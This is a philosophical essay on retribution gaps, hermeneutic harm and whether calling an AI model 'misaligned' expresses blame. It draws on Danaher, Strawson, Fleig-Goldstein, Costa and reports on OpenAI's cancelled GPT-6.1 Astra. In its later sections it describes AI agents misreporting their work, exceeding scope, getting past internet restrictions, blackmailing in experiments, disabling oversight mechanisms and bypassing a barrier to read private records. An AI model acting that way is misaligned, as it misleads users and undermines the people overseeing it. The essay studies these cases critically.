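In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) distinguishes two things that victims may lack, compensation and retribution. The law can arrange compensation fairly easily through insurance funds or through strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it could not have foreseen it. Retribution is the punishment of a wrongdoer because they deserve it, and insurance cannot provide it because nobody can deserve punishment on another's behalf.

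According to Danaher, people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer, and robots will cause more harm as people use them for more things. But a robot lacks the mental capacities that culpability requires, and its makers often won't have been malicious, reckless or grossly negligent. Even when they bear some blame, it may be slight and shared among a large team. People will then want to punish someone when nobody deserves punishment. Danaher calls this mismatch the retribution gap.

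Danaher's evidence for the first step is psychological. People readily see agents behind events, every known society punishes, and in experiments people pay to punish those who break a group's rules. They also tend to match the punishment to the offender's guilt, even when they say they punish to deter. But this evidence concerns punishment, and resentment doesn't always aim at punishment. A woman who resents a friend for mocking her may want an apology and not want him to suffer, so it is unclear how far the evidence applies to her.

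Danaher concedes that a strict believer in retribution has nothing to complain of, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. His concern is that frustrated people might pick scapegoats or lose faith in courts that find nobody guilty. He adds that opponents of retribution could welcome the gap as a chance to win support for a different approach to crime. After a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation, although none of those vans had hit her.

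Danaher argues that attacking a machine does not close the gap, even though it gives people something to punish. His example is Basil Fawlty, the hotelier in a British television comedy who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. A person who satisfies the urge to punish in this way has tricked himself. Danaher cites experiments in which people blamed a robot more when it was more autonomous and less when it explained what it was doing. In another, people held robots less responsible the less human the robots looked. A company could exploit these tendencies by designing a machine that draws blame away from the company. Studies by Lima and colleagues found only weak signs that people shift blame from developers to machines, but none of the participants faced a machine designed to draw blame.

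### Making sense of a harm

Victims want to understand what happened to them, as well as to see someone punished. Andrew Rebera, in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024), argues that people reach this understanding partly by adjusting their reactive attitudes. A cyclist knocked off her bicycle may be furious with the driver. Her anger fades if she hears that he swerved to miss a child, and hardens if she hears that he was watching a film. In adjusting her anger, she also settles whether the collision was an accident or an act of contempt.

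Rebera thinks AI agents can disrupt this process. The maintainer can stop resenting several dishonest people once he learns that one AI agent ran all the accounts, but he then has no clear reason either to keep his resentment or to drop it. AISI could not tell him how far the agent took him for a character in a test, and even if it could, he might not know whether an agent's motives can wrong anyone.

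Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, use the term "hermeneutic harm" for the pain of being unable, over a long period, to make sense of an event. They cite research in which relatives of murder victims grieved longer when the justice system limited what they could find out. They also quote Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered under apartheid. She told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

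In both examples there was a culprit, but the families could not find out who it was or what he had done. When a harm has no culprit, further information will not produce one. People do come to terms with such harms, often by calling them bad luck, and Rebera and colleagues accept that this can be enough. To explain why it may fail with AI systems, they describe a self-driving car that calculates that stopping at a crossing would cause a pile-up behind it, and so drives into a pedestrian. She may understand the calculation perfectly and still believe that nobody should have subjected her to it. "Bad luck" is a poor description of an injury that the car selected. But she can also put her objection to the people who decided that a car might injure her to spare others.

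Rebera and colleagues claim that AI raises the risk of this harm, but they rely on hypothetical cases, so the size of the risk is unknown. Researchers could follow people who had lost a job or been refused a loan, some through a human decision and some through an AI system's. Everyone would receive the same explanation, and months later the researchers would ask them whether they were still searching for a reason.

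On their account, even a false story can help a victim make sense of an event if it is coherent and fits her other beliefs. The pedestrian might therefore find peace by deciding that the car despised her. Her resentment would be understandable and perhaps useful to her, but fitting only if the car had an attitude toward her.

### Civilians under autonomous weapons

Some supporters of autonomous weapons hope that precise, unemotional machines will kill fewer bystanders and so provoke less hatred when armies fight insurgents. The chapter *Autonomous Weapons and Reactive Attitudes* draws on Strawson to argue that people may be unable to give up reactive attitudes toward such weapons entirely, and that civilians may resent the weapons as free agents. Some resentment of lethal force is inevitable, and the chapter concludes that replacing soldiers with machines is an unreliable way to reduce it.

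The chapter contrasts this response with the weapons' deterministic nature. On Strawson's view, determinism does not make the resentment a mistake, since it does not exempt anyone from reactive attitudes.

The practical conclusion holds however civilians see the weapon. Villagers who regard a drone as mere equipment may resent the army all the more for leaving the decision about their lives to it. Even if the army killed fewer of them than before, they might hate it just as much, and with good reason, if they took its use of machines to mean that no one thought them worth a human decision.

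### What the replies deny

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He thinks people's practices of responsibility are flexible enough to include new technology, so he rejects the premise that machines fall wholly outside them. But his "technological answerability" may be limited, since it doesn't make a machine a fitting target of resentment.

Others dispute the claim that the humans involved lack control. They argue that developers, managers, operators and regulators each controlled something, so there are usually too many responsible people, and the difficulty is dividing the blame among them. This seems right about many ordinary failures. But several people's small oversights don't add up to an intention to deceive, so dividing the blame may not answer the complaint of someone who was lied to.

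*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) criticises the concept of a responsibility gap as defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Having nobody to blame is different from not knowing whom to blame. Mhlauli did not know whom to blame, and an investigation might have helped her.

Peter Königs doubts that a responsibility gap would be troubling even if there were one. He questions the step from a gap to a moral problem, not the premises about control and machines. In Sparrow's argument, that step is the claim that someone must be responsible for deaths in war. Outside war, Königs's doubt is hard to dismiss. If self-driving cars killed far fewer people than human drivers do, but a few of the deaths were nobody's fault, most people would probably accept the trade-off. They might insist on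 compensation and an investigation, but both are possible when nobody is at fault.

Steven Kraaijeveld's *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the intuitions behind the wish for retribution. It classes them as deontological, meaning that they treat some acts as right or required apart from their consequences, and applies a debunking argument to them. A debunking argument undermines a belief by showing that whatever produced it was not tracking the truth, as when a walker stops trusting a compass because there is a magnet in his pocket. If the argument works, Danaher can no longer appeal to philosophers who think that the urge to punish is correct. People may still feel that urge, however, and the danger of scapegoating may remain.

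It is less clear whether resentment would survive such an argument. Someone could stop believing that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and still resent them for their disregard. But Strawson thought that being prepared to see an offender suffer punishment belongs with the other reactive attitudes, so he would probably doubt that anyone could give it up without affecting the rest.

A more practical proposal is for someone to accept responsibility willingly, on the view that responsibility doesn't always require control. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check" by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener also proposes that people take responsibility willingly. Ministers sometimes do this when they resign over a blunder by officials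 they have never met.

Danaher illustrates the danger of imposing such responsibility by law with the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. After the Second World War, an American tribunal sentenced him to death for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know of the crimes. Many people regard his execution as unjust. Someone who volunteers for responsibility has less to complain of. She can take on a duty to explain, to compensate and to prevent a repetition, but accepting blame does not make her the person who showed contempt for the victims. Similarly, a mother who says "blame me" for her son's cruelty does not become the one who was cruel. Willing acceptance can give victims someone who must answer to them, but their resentment will fit her only for what she did herself. If a company refuses to answer for its machine,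 victims have a further grievance, because the refusal is the company's own act.

### Refused care and nH Predict

In 2023, families of dead patients brought a class action against UnitedHealth Group, an American insurer. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) reports their allegation that an algorithm called nH Predict systematically denied patients post-hospital care that physicians had approved. The families also allege that the company knew the tool had a 90 percent error rate and kept using it, expecting fewer than 1 percent of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that the tool was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still in progress when the paper came out in April 2026.

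Also, if the error rate comes from denials that patients appealed, it may be much higher than the rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

Neither side's account contains a responsibility gap, because in both of them people had control. If the families are right, UnitedHealth knew it was refusing sick people care they needed and relied on them not to fight back. That is plain disregard, and resenting the company for it is fitting. If the company is right, human reviewers made the decisions, and the families can ask them why if they refused care wrongly.

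Neither version seems to make the algorithm a fitting target for anger, either. If reviewers had used a printed table with the same errors, and the company had known as much about it, the families would have the same complaint, and nobody would resent the table. Even the functionalist theory of desire gives no obvious reason to treat nH Predict differently, because a tool that only makes predictions isn't pursuing anything.

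The families may well suffer the harm that Rebera describes. They cannot tell whether to resent a policy, a careless reviewer or nobody until a court or the company establishes who decided what.

Killoran and Park think AI systems cannot be responsible, but that institutions should study the blame people direct at them. Blame that expresses bewilderment about how a system works points to a lack of transparency. Blame for being overruled suggests that people have lost authority they ought to have kept, and moral condemnation suggests that the system has violated a norm people care about. Sorting complaints this way could help a regulator who has ten thousand to read, but it also involves taking the objective stance toward the complainants. A widow who writes that the insurer wronged her husband has made a claim, and filing it as a signal of system failure doesn't answer it. If the signals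 lead to human accountability, as Killoran and Park want, somebody will eventually have to answer her.

### An agent in private records

An AI agent that acts on its own is a harder case than a predictive tool. Suppose a company's agent, while gathering public health data, opens non-public files on a government health portal, though nobody at the company asked it to. A patient whose records were among the files hears about it months later.

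She has several people to be angry with. The company ran an agent that could reach the portal, and the company failed to notice what the agent was doing. If it also delayed telling her, that is a separate wrong. The government may have left the files poorly protected. She can demand an explanation from each, and a good explanation would describe what the agent opened, what became of the data and what has changed since.

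If she has all that and is still angry, she may be angry at the agent, and whether that anger fits depends on how the agent got to the files. If it followed an ordinary link, with no sign that the page was private, it did only what a simple program for copying web pages would have done, and she has no more reason to resent it than to resent the program. If it recognised that the files were off limits and got around the barrier because that was quicker, no human chose this, and on the desire-based view it shows indifference to the people in the files. She could then call the agent unscrupulous and the company careless. Whether she could also resent the agent depends on whether it could understand her complaint.

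If a crude program, rather than the agent, had sent the maintainer the same malicious code a thousand times, he would have been annoyed and could have blamed whoever released it. But he would have had no lies to complain of, and his anger at the humans involved does not cover the agent's lies.

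## Whether calling a model misaligned expresses blame

A patient who learned that an AI agent had bypassed a barrier to read her records might call the agent unscrupulous. Its developer would more likely call it misaligned, meaning that its goals or conduct depart from what its makers or users intend, or from what is right. Developers apply this technical-sounding term to models that lie, hide what they have done or ignore limits, and people resent one another for such things. If calling a model misaligned is a way of blaming it, engineers who would never admit to resenting software may be doing something close to that when they use the term.

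### What developers mean by the word

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. They classify the dangers by cause. The adversary is the user in cases of misuse and the AI system in cases of misalignment, where the system "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend. If the system did not know that harm would follow, they call the event a mistake, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance.

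Other definitions leave out knowledge. In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, a critical essay on AI safety research, Costa (2026) quotes one that defines misalignment as a conflict between the goals a model pursues and the goals its deployer intended. She also cites a survey with a more demanding definition, under which an aligned system must act in line with human intentions and values. She writes that in practice, developers usually count a system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless by the company's own criteria.

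A model can be aligned under one of these definitions and misaligned under another. A model that refuses its deployer's order to falsify safety records is misaligned by the deployer's standard, though a clerk who refused the same order would deserve praise. If an army built a drone to kill indiscriminately, the drone would be aligned with its makers' goals as long as it did so. So a person can call a model misaligned without criticising it if she does not share the standard it failed to meet.

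### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Usually, though, the speaker does share the standard. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help but did poorly on tests of alignment, which the article explains as how well a model adheres to what humans want it to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, as it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went beyond what OpenAI calls its "scope authorization" by continuing without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

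Jain added that the model had improved on "model laziness", and that developers have to balance keeping a model within its scope against keeping it from giving up too easily. Deception and laziness are vices in a person. If a manager told a newspaper that her assistant was less lazy than last year but lied more about his work, he would have good reason to feel accused, but it is less obvious that Jain accused anyone.

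### Diagnosis, criticism or accusation

Calling a model misaligned might be a diagnosis, like saying that a kitchen scale is miscalibrated. A cook who says this stops trusting the scale but doesn't think badly of it. A diagnosis can also be serious, and it can be about something that acts. A vet may say that a dog has become too dangerous to keep, and recommend drastic measures, without holding anything against the dog. So neither alarm about a model nor a decision to cancel it shows that anyone blames it. The diagnostic reading also fits Jain's remark about balance, since engineers who correct one fault in an instrument often introduce another.

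Unlike a faulty scale, a model can conceal its errors. If it misreports its work because of what it is trying to achieve, calling it misaligned attributes the fault to its motives and so criticises its character. Anthropic's report on blackmail by AI agents, as Costa quotes it, compares a misaligned model to "a previously-trusted coworker or employee" who begins to work against the company. Someone who calls such an employee disloyal is criticising him, even if she says it calmly. Altehenger and her co-authors blame Tesber, the indifferent taxi, in this way. This is blame in the attributability sense, because it concerns what the agent is like.

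Calling a model misaligned might also be an accusation, expressing resentment or indignation. People often use the word after somebody has suffered a wrong. Someone who calls the agent with the fake identities misaligned may say it as she would call a man a cheat, meaning that the agent owed the maintainer the truth. Developers, too, do more than make technical adjustments. Costa reports that Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026, a statement of values written for its Claude models to read, and hopes the models will embrace those values as their own. If Strawson is right that making a demand involves being prone to resentment when it is ignored, a developer who sincerely demanded honesty of a model could not treat its lies as mere technical faults.

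Different speakers may well use "misaligned" in each of these ways. Ordinary usage can show which of them belongs to the word's meaning and which the speaker adds.

### When training explains the conduct

A woman who accuses a man of treading on her hand will withdraw the accusation if she learns that someone pushed him, but developers still call a model misaligned after learning that faulty training caused its conduct. Shah and colleagues identify two broad sources of misalignment: faulty training inputs, such as bad data or badly chosen rewards, and flaws in the model's cognition that have some other cause. In one of their examples, training rewards a share-trading system for making money and penalises it only when someone catches it trading on inside information, so the process may favour a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate. A human trader might offer such a belief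 as an excuse, especially if his employer had drilled it into him, but Shah and colleagues count it as a form of misalignment.

This is evidence against reading "misaligned" as an accusation, since an accuser would at least soften the charge. Criticism of character can still hold after such an explanation, as Altehenger and her co-authors argued about ruthlessness.

Shah and colleagues withdraw the verdict of misalignment when a system lacked relevant information. If it jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody has told it so, they call the result a mistake. This allowance resembles Strawson's "he hadn't realized", but it does not show that the system has a will or that the verdict concerns its regard for people. Anyone who diagnoses a fault has to separate it from interference by the surroundings. The cook makes the same allowance for her scale, since a wrong reading does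 not show that the scale is miscalibrated if a child had a thumb on the pan.

### Systems too simple to blame

Shah and colleagues' examples of misalignment include programs that help lenders decide on loan applications and disproportionately reject minority applicants. An applicant who discovers this may be furious with the lender, not the program. Yet it sounds natural to call the program misaligned. If the word always expressed resentment, this would sound as odd as accusing a coffee table of contempt. The program is also a problem for the character reading, because it is hard to find any motive in it to criticise.

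A defender of either reading could reply that the same word can describe one thing and criticize another, as "cold" does with soup and a host. Similarly, "misaligned" might only describe the loan program but condemn the agent that lied. The reply is fair, but it makes the condemnation depend on what the speaker believes about the agent. The two cases share only a factor in the system or its training that leads to harm and that the system's makers would not endorse as a reason for producing the output.

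### What developers do next

Developers who find a model misaligned respond by managing it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate what made the model worse and to keep refining the underlying model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that this will include further reinforcement learning. Mint describes wider measures, including new monitoring of OpenAI's agents and stricter safeguards for the engineers who test them. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models, which did not include GPT-6.1 Astra, after an agent got past its internet restrictions. Investigating, retraining, monitoring and confining a model all belong to the objective stance, and none of them involves addressing a complaint to it.

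Employers also suspend and retrain people they blame, so these measures alone do not show whether a developer blames a model. Asking what would end the response is more informative, as it is with resentment and frustration. A manager whose assistant lied about his work may still want the assistant to admit it, even after training has made him perfectly reliable. But if retraining makes a model honest and good tests confirm this, its developer has nothing more to want from it.

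Developers do sometimes ask a model to admit misbehavior. Costa mentions that OpenAI proposed "confessions" in December 2025 as a way of keeping language models honest, taking the idea from the confessional. But a developer wants a confession in order to find out what happened, not to grant absolution as a priest does, and a complete and reliable log would serve that purpose at least as well.

Anthropic's constitution looks more like a demand, because it gives the model reasons, but giving reasons can also be a way of managing something. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, borrows a scale from Michael Levin that ranks systems by the most efficient way to influence them. Changing what a clock does requires altering its mechanism, while a pigeon responds to rewards and some systems respond to arguments. Language models can often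 be placed near the arguments end, so a developer may write to a model because that is an efficient way to influence it, as a trainer gives a pigeon grain. Strawson thought that someone taking the objective stance toward a person can at most pretend to reason with them. With a language model, pretending might work as well as actually reasoning, and an observer could not easily tell which the developer was doing.

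### The word inside a conditional

The view that to call a model misaligned is just to blame it is close to one that Peter Geach rejected, that to call an act voluntary is just to hold someone responsible for it. Geach, drawing on a point of Gottlob Frege's, later raised the same objection to A. J. Ayer's view that a person who says "Stealing is wrong" states no fact about stealing and only expresses disapproval. The objection is now called the Frege–Geach problem. Someone can say "If stealing is wrong, then getting your little brother to steal is wrong" without disapproving of anything, because she has not said that stealing is wrong. But if she also accepts that stealing is wrong, she can validly infer that getting her brother to steal is wrong. The inference works only if "stealing is wrong" means the same on its own as it does after "if", so expressing disapproval cannot be its whole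 meaning.

A decision about release can follow the same pattern:

1. If the model is misaligned, its developer should not release it.
2. The model is misaligned.
3. So its developer should not release it.

Someone who accepts the first line is not accusing a model of anything, since a company could adopt that line as a rule before the model exists. If "misaligned" only expressed resentment in the second line, its meaning would change between the two lines and the conclusion would not follow. The conclusion does follow, so the word must describe something.

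Philosophers who follow Ayer have tried to repair his view. Simon Blackburn suggested that the conditional about stealing expresses disapproval of people who disapprove of stealing but not of getting a brother to steal. Critics replied that such a person has a moral fault but hasn't contradicted herself, whereas someone who accepts the first two lines of Geach's argument and rejects the third has. Applied to AI, Blackburn's proposal would treat a company's release rule as an opinion about who ought to resent whom, which hardly anyone writing such a rule has in mind.

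Geach's argument does not, however, rule out a word that describes a model and that people also use to condemn it. The word "liar" makes sense in the conditional "If he is a liar, don't lend him money," and calling him a liar to his face is still an accusation.

### Who is in a position to say it

A man who lies to his wife every day may be right that his friend is a liar, but the friend can answer that he is in no position to say so. Philosophers say that he lacks the standing to blame. He lost it through hypocrisy, and people can also lose it through complicity, as when someone plans a burglary and then condemns the burglar. A diagnosis does not require standing. A mechanic who neglects her own car can tell a customer that his wheels are misaligned, and her diagnosis is just as good even if she knocked them out of line herself at the last service.

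If calling a model misaligned expressed blame, OpenAI would have less standing than almost anyone to say it of GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI trained the model and would share responsibility for the wrong it was condemning. Yet when a developer finds that its model is misaligned, the developer is the one we most want to hear from, and it would be wrong to keep quiet. This suggests that calling a model misaligned does not express blame.

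People object when companies talk about misbehaving machines. Costa compares such talk to saying that an atomic bomb, in a crisis of misalignment, detonated of its own accord. She worries that it shifts responsibility from people to the machine, and cites research suggesting that consumers more readily forgive systems with human traits. But her objection is that the company leaves out its own role. Someone who answers "The model is misaligned" with "Yes, and you made it that way" agrees that the model is misaligned and also blames the company.

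### Words that describe and condemn

By itself, "misaligned" describes a fault that may or may not lie in anything like a motive. Developers usually also say how a model is misaligned, and they use stronger words to do so. Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "brave" thick because they both describe and evaluate conduct. A person who calls a remark cruel describes its likely effect and the attitude behind it, and also condemns it.

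"Deceptive", "sabotage" and "scheming" are thick words, meaning that they both describe and evaluate, but they differ in how much they imply about a mind. A half-empty cereal box can be deceptive without intending anything. Sabotage requires intent, so rust can ruin an engine without sabotaging it. Scheming requires a plan and an effort to hide it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reports that researchers define it as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals".

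One can test how much of a thick word is description by trying to state the same finding neutrally. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports Jain as saying that the model fell short in "how it communicates back to the user" about the work it has done. This wording is much less condemnatory than "deception", but also less informative. A model might report its work wrongly because it has lost track of a long task. Calling it deceptive, in the sense that matters between people, means that it had the truth available and misled the user anyway.

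Costa describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop. Claudius claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon, and later announced that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. These were false reports about its own actions, yet researchers call them hallucinations, and few people would call them lies. To decide whether GPT-6.1 Astra lied or hallucinated, one would compare its reports with what its records contained at the time. If it reported success when its records showed failure, and did so mainly when failure would have counted against it, "deception" would be the accurate word. If its errors made it look worse as often as better, they would be more like Claudius's hallucinations.

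"Scheming" needs even more care. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to attempt. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told models to pursue a goal such as efficient public transport, that nothing else mattered, and that they must succeed at all costs. The models then came across information that their developers wanted something else, and some disabled an oversight mechanism. An employee who did this would be unscrupulous, but he would also be doing as he was told. The result is good evidence that the models could undermine oversight, but weaker evidence about their character.

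### Breaking a commitment and failing to conform

A thick word condemns a system most clearly if the system violated a norm it held. Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes violating a norm in this way from merely failing to conform to it. A driver committed to the speed limit who misses a sign has violated a norm, and others may hold her to account. A faulty thermostat that overheats a room has only failed to conform, and the right response is to repair it. Likewise, a system that tells the truth without being committed to honesty merely conforms, so it deserves no praise for its truthfulness.

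Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein says that a commitment involves being ready to criticise oneself, or accept criticism, for falling short, and to try to do better. Since nobody can directly observe this readiness inside a model, he proposes a behavioural test. A system is committed to a norm if, when its limits change, it still meets the norm as well as they allow, switching its approach when the old one stops working. The harder the conditions under which it does this, the stronger the commitment. For example, a vegan who would refuse meat even while starving on an island is more strongly committed than one who eats it when a restaurant offers nothing else.

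Fleig-Goldstein also distinguishes failures by the limits that cause them. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking her dangerously deserves no ticket. If she misses it because she is upset about work, she deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. If she misses it because she is drunk, and is caught driving drunk twice more, she should lose her licence. He argues that AI systems fail in ways that have no human counterpart, so people will have to decide afresh which failures to excuse, which to forgive and which to treat as signs of incompetence.

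The test could apply to a model that misreports its work. If a tester points out a false report and the model's later reports are accurate, even on harder tasks, the model has some commitment to honest reporting and the false report was a lapse. Fleig-Goldstein contrasts this with image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised, and drew the elephant again. A model that similarly kept misreporting after being corrected would lack the commitment.

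Fleig-Goldstein says that two systems are aligned if and only if they have the same normative commitments. A model misaligned with its users about honesty would therefore lack their commitment to it. He also holds that a system that violates a norm it isn't committed to is incompetent and not morally accountable. Calling a model misaligned about honesty would then imply that it can't be blamed for dishonesty, although an aligned model that lapsed could be. He accepts something similar about people. He denies that anyone is both competent and beyond reform, and he treats severe sanctions such as confinement as ways of excluding the incompetent, not as punishment they deserve.

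This account of blame seems too generous. A landlord who has never cared about fairness and turns away tenants because of their race lacks a commitment his victims think he should have, and they resent him for lacking it. If blame requires only that its target can understand a complaint, a misaligned model would not be exempt from blame just because it never shared our commitments.

The behavioural test may also count too many things as commitments. Fleig-Goldstein says that a potential addict's disposition to take a drug isn't a commitment to taking it. But an addict who finds a new supplier whenever the old one disappears, and adapts to every obstacle, would pass the test while wishing he could stop and without thinking he ought to continue. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster clever enough to order its own bread would be committed to toasting, though too weakly to be responsible. A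 resourceful AI agent would likewise count as committed to finishing its task, but that wouldn't show whether it accepts any norm against lying along the way.

### Whether the vocabulary invents an agent

Costa thinks the problem starts earlier, with the vocabulary. Engineers call a model "agentic" when they set it up as an AI agent. In her view, this builds agency into the description, and researchers then "discover" it in their results. She draws on Friedrich Nietzsche's argument that grammar makes us supply a doer for every deed, so that saying a model blackmailed someone in most runs presupposes something that chose to do it. Costa would ask instead how probable a certain text is, given a certain story. Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly revised the story to make the harmful outcome more likely, so she attributes the high rate to their design.

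Costa finds the same projection in a paper that defines misalignment by a model's "internal goals", calls those goals unintended, and then uses the term "intent misalignment". She thinks it is contradictory to attribute intent to something whose goals are unintended. There is no contradiction if "unintended" means that the developers did not intend the goals, because the model could still intend them, just as a teenager can intend to climb out of a window when her parents never intended it.

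Costa's own description also has a weakness. She explains the blackmail as text that coheres with a story full of betrayals, and Claudius's blazer as text that coheres with an incoherent situation, since the shop's suppliers were partly make-believe. If both sense and nonsense count as coherence, we can't use coherence to predict which a model will produce. Costa offers her terms as provisional, and they are a useful warning against reading a motive into every sentence. But describing output as probable text doesn't rule out describing it in terms of goals, and both descriptions can be true of a system whose text varies with what would achieve a result.

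Shah and colleagues show how one might use terms such as "knows" without assuming an inner speaker or a feeling, by defining them by function. When they write that a system "knows" it is causing harm, they require only that the reason for the harm be a factor the system could in principle predict. The system need not be able to put this into words, and it is enough if researchers could train a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect the factor.

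Such definitions can be difficult to apply. Fleig-Goldstein cites work in which probes meant to detect what a model represents as true failed when the sentences contained a simple negation, which is one reason he prefers to test behaviour. The definitions also make the words true of AI systems by removing part of their ordinary meaning. A biased loan program "knowingly" harms applicants under Shah and colleagues' definition, although it has none of the awareness that makes knowing harm worse than accidental harm between people. A reader who does not have the definition in mind will take the word in its ordinary sense and add the condemnation it usually implies.

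Words can stop expressing condemnation over time. "Malignant" comes from a Latin word for ill-willed, but doctors now use it to describe tumours, which nobody resents. "Deceptive" and "scheming" still express condemnation, since most people still use them mainly to describe other people.

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Observers were thrilled when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Because Summerfield and colleagues take the risk of scheming seriously, they ask researchers to add control conditions, state their theories clearly and avoid mental terms that the evidence doesn't warrant. An engineer can follow this advice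 without giving up strong words. She can write that a model reported tests it had never run, and her colleagues will know what to fix. If she also says that it deceived the user, she needs further evidence about what the model had represented and what the false report was for.
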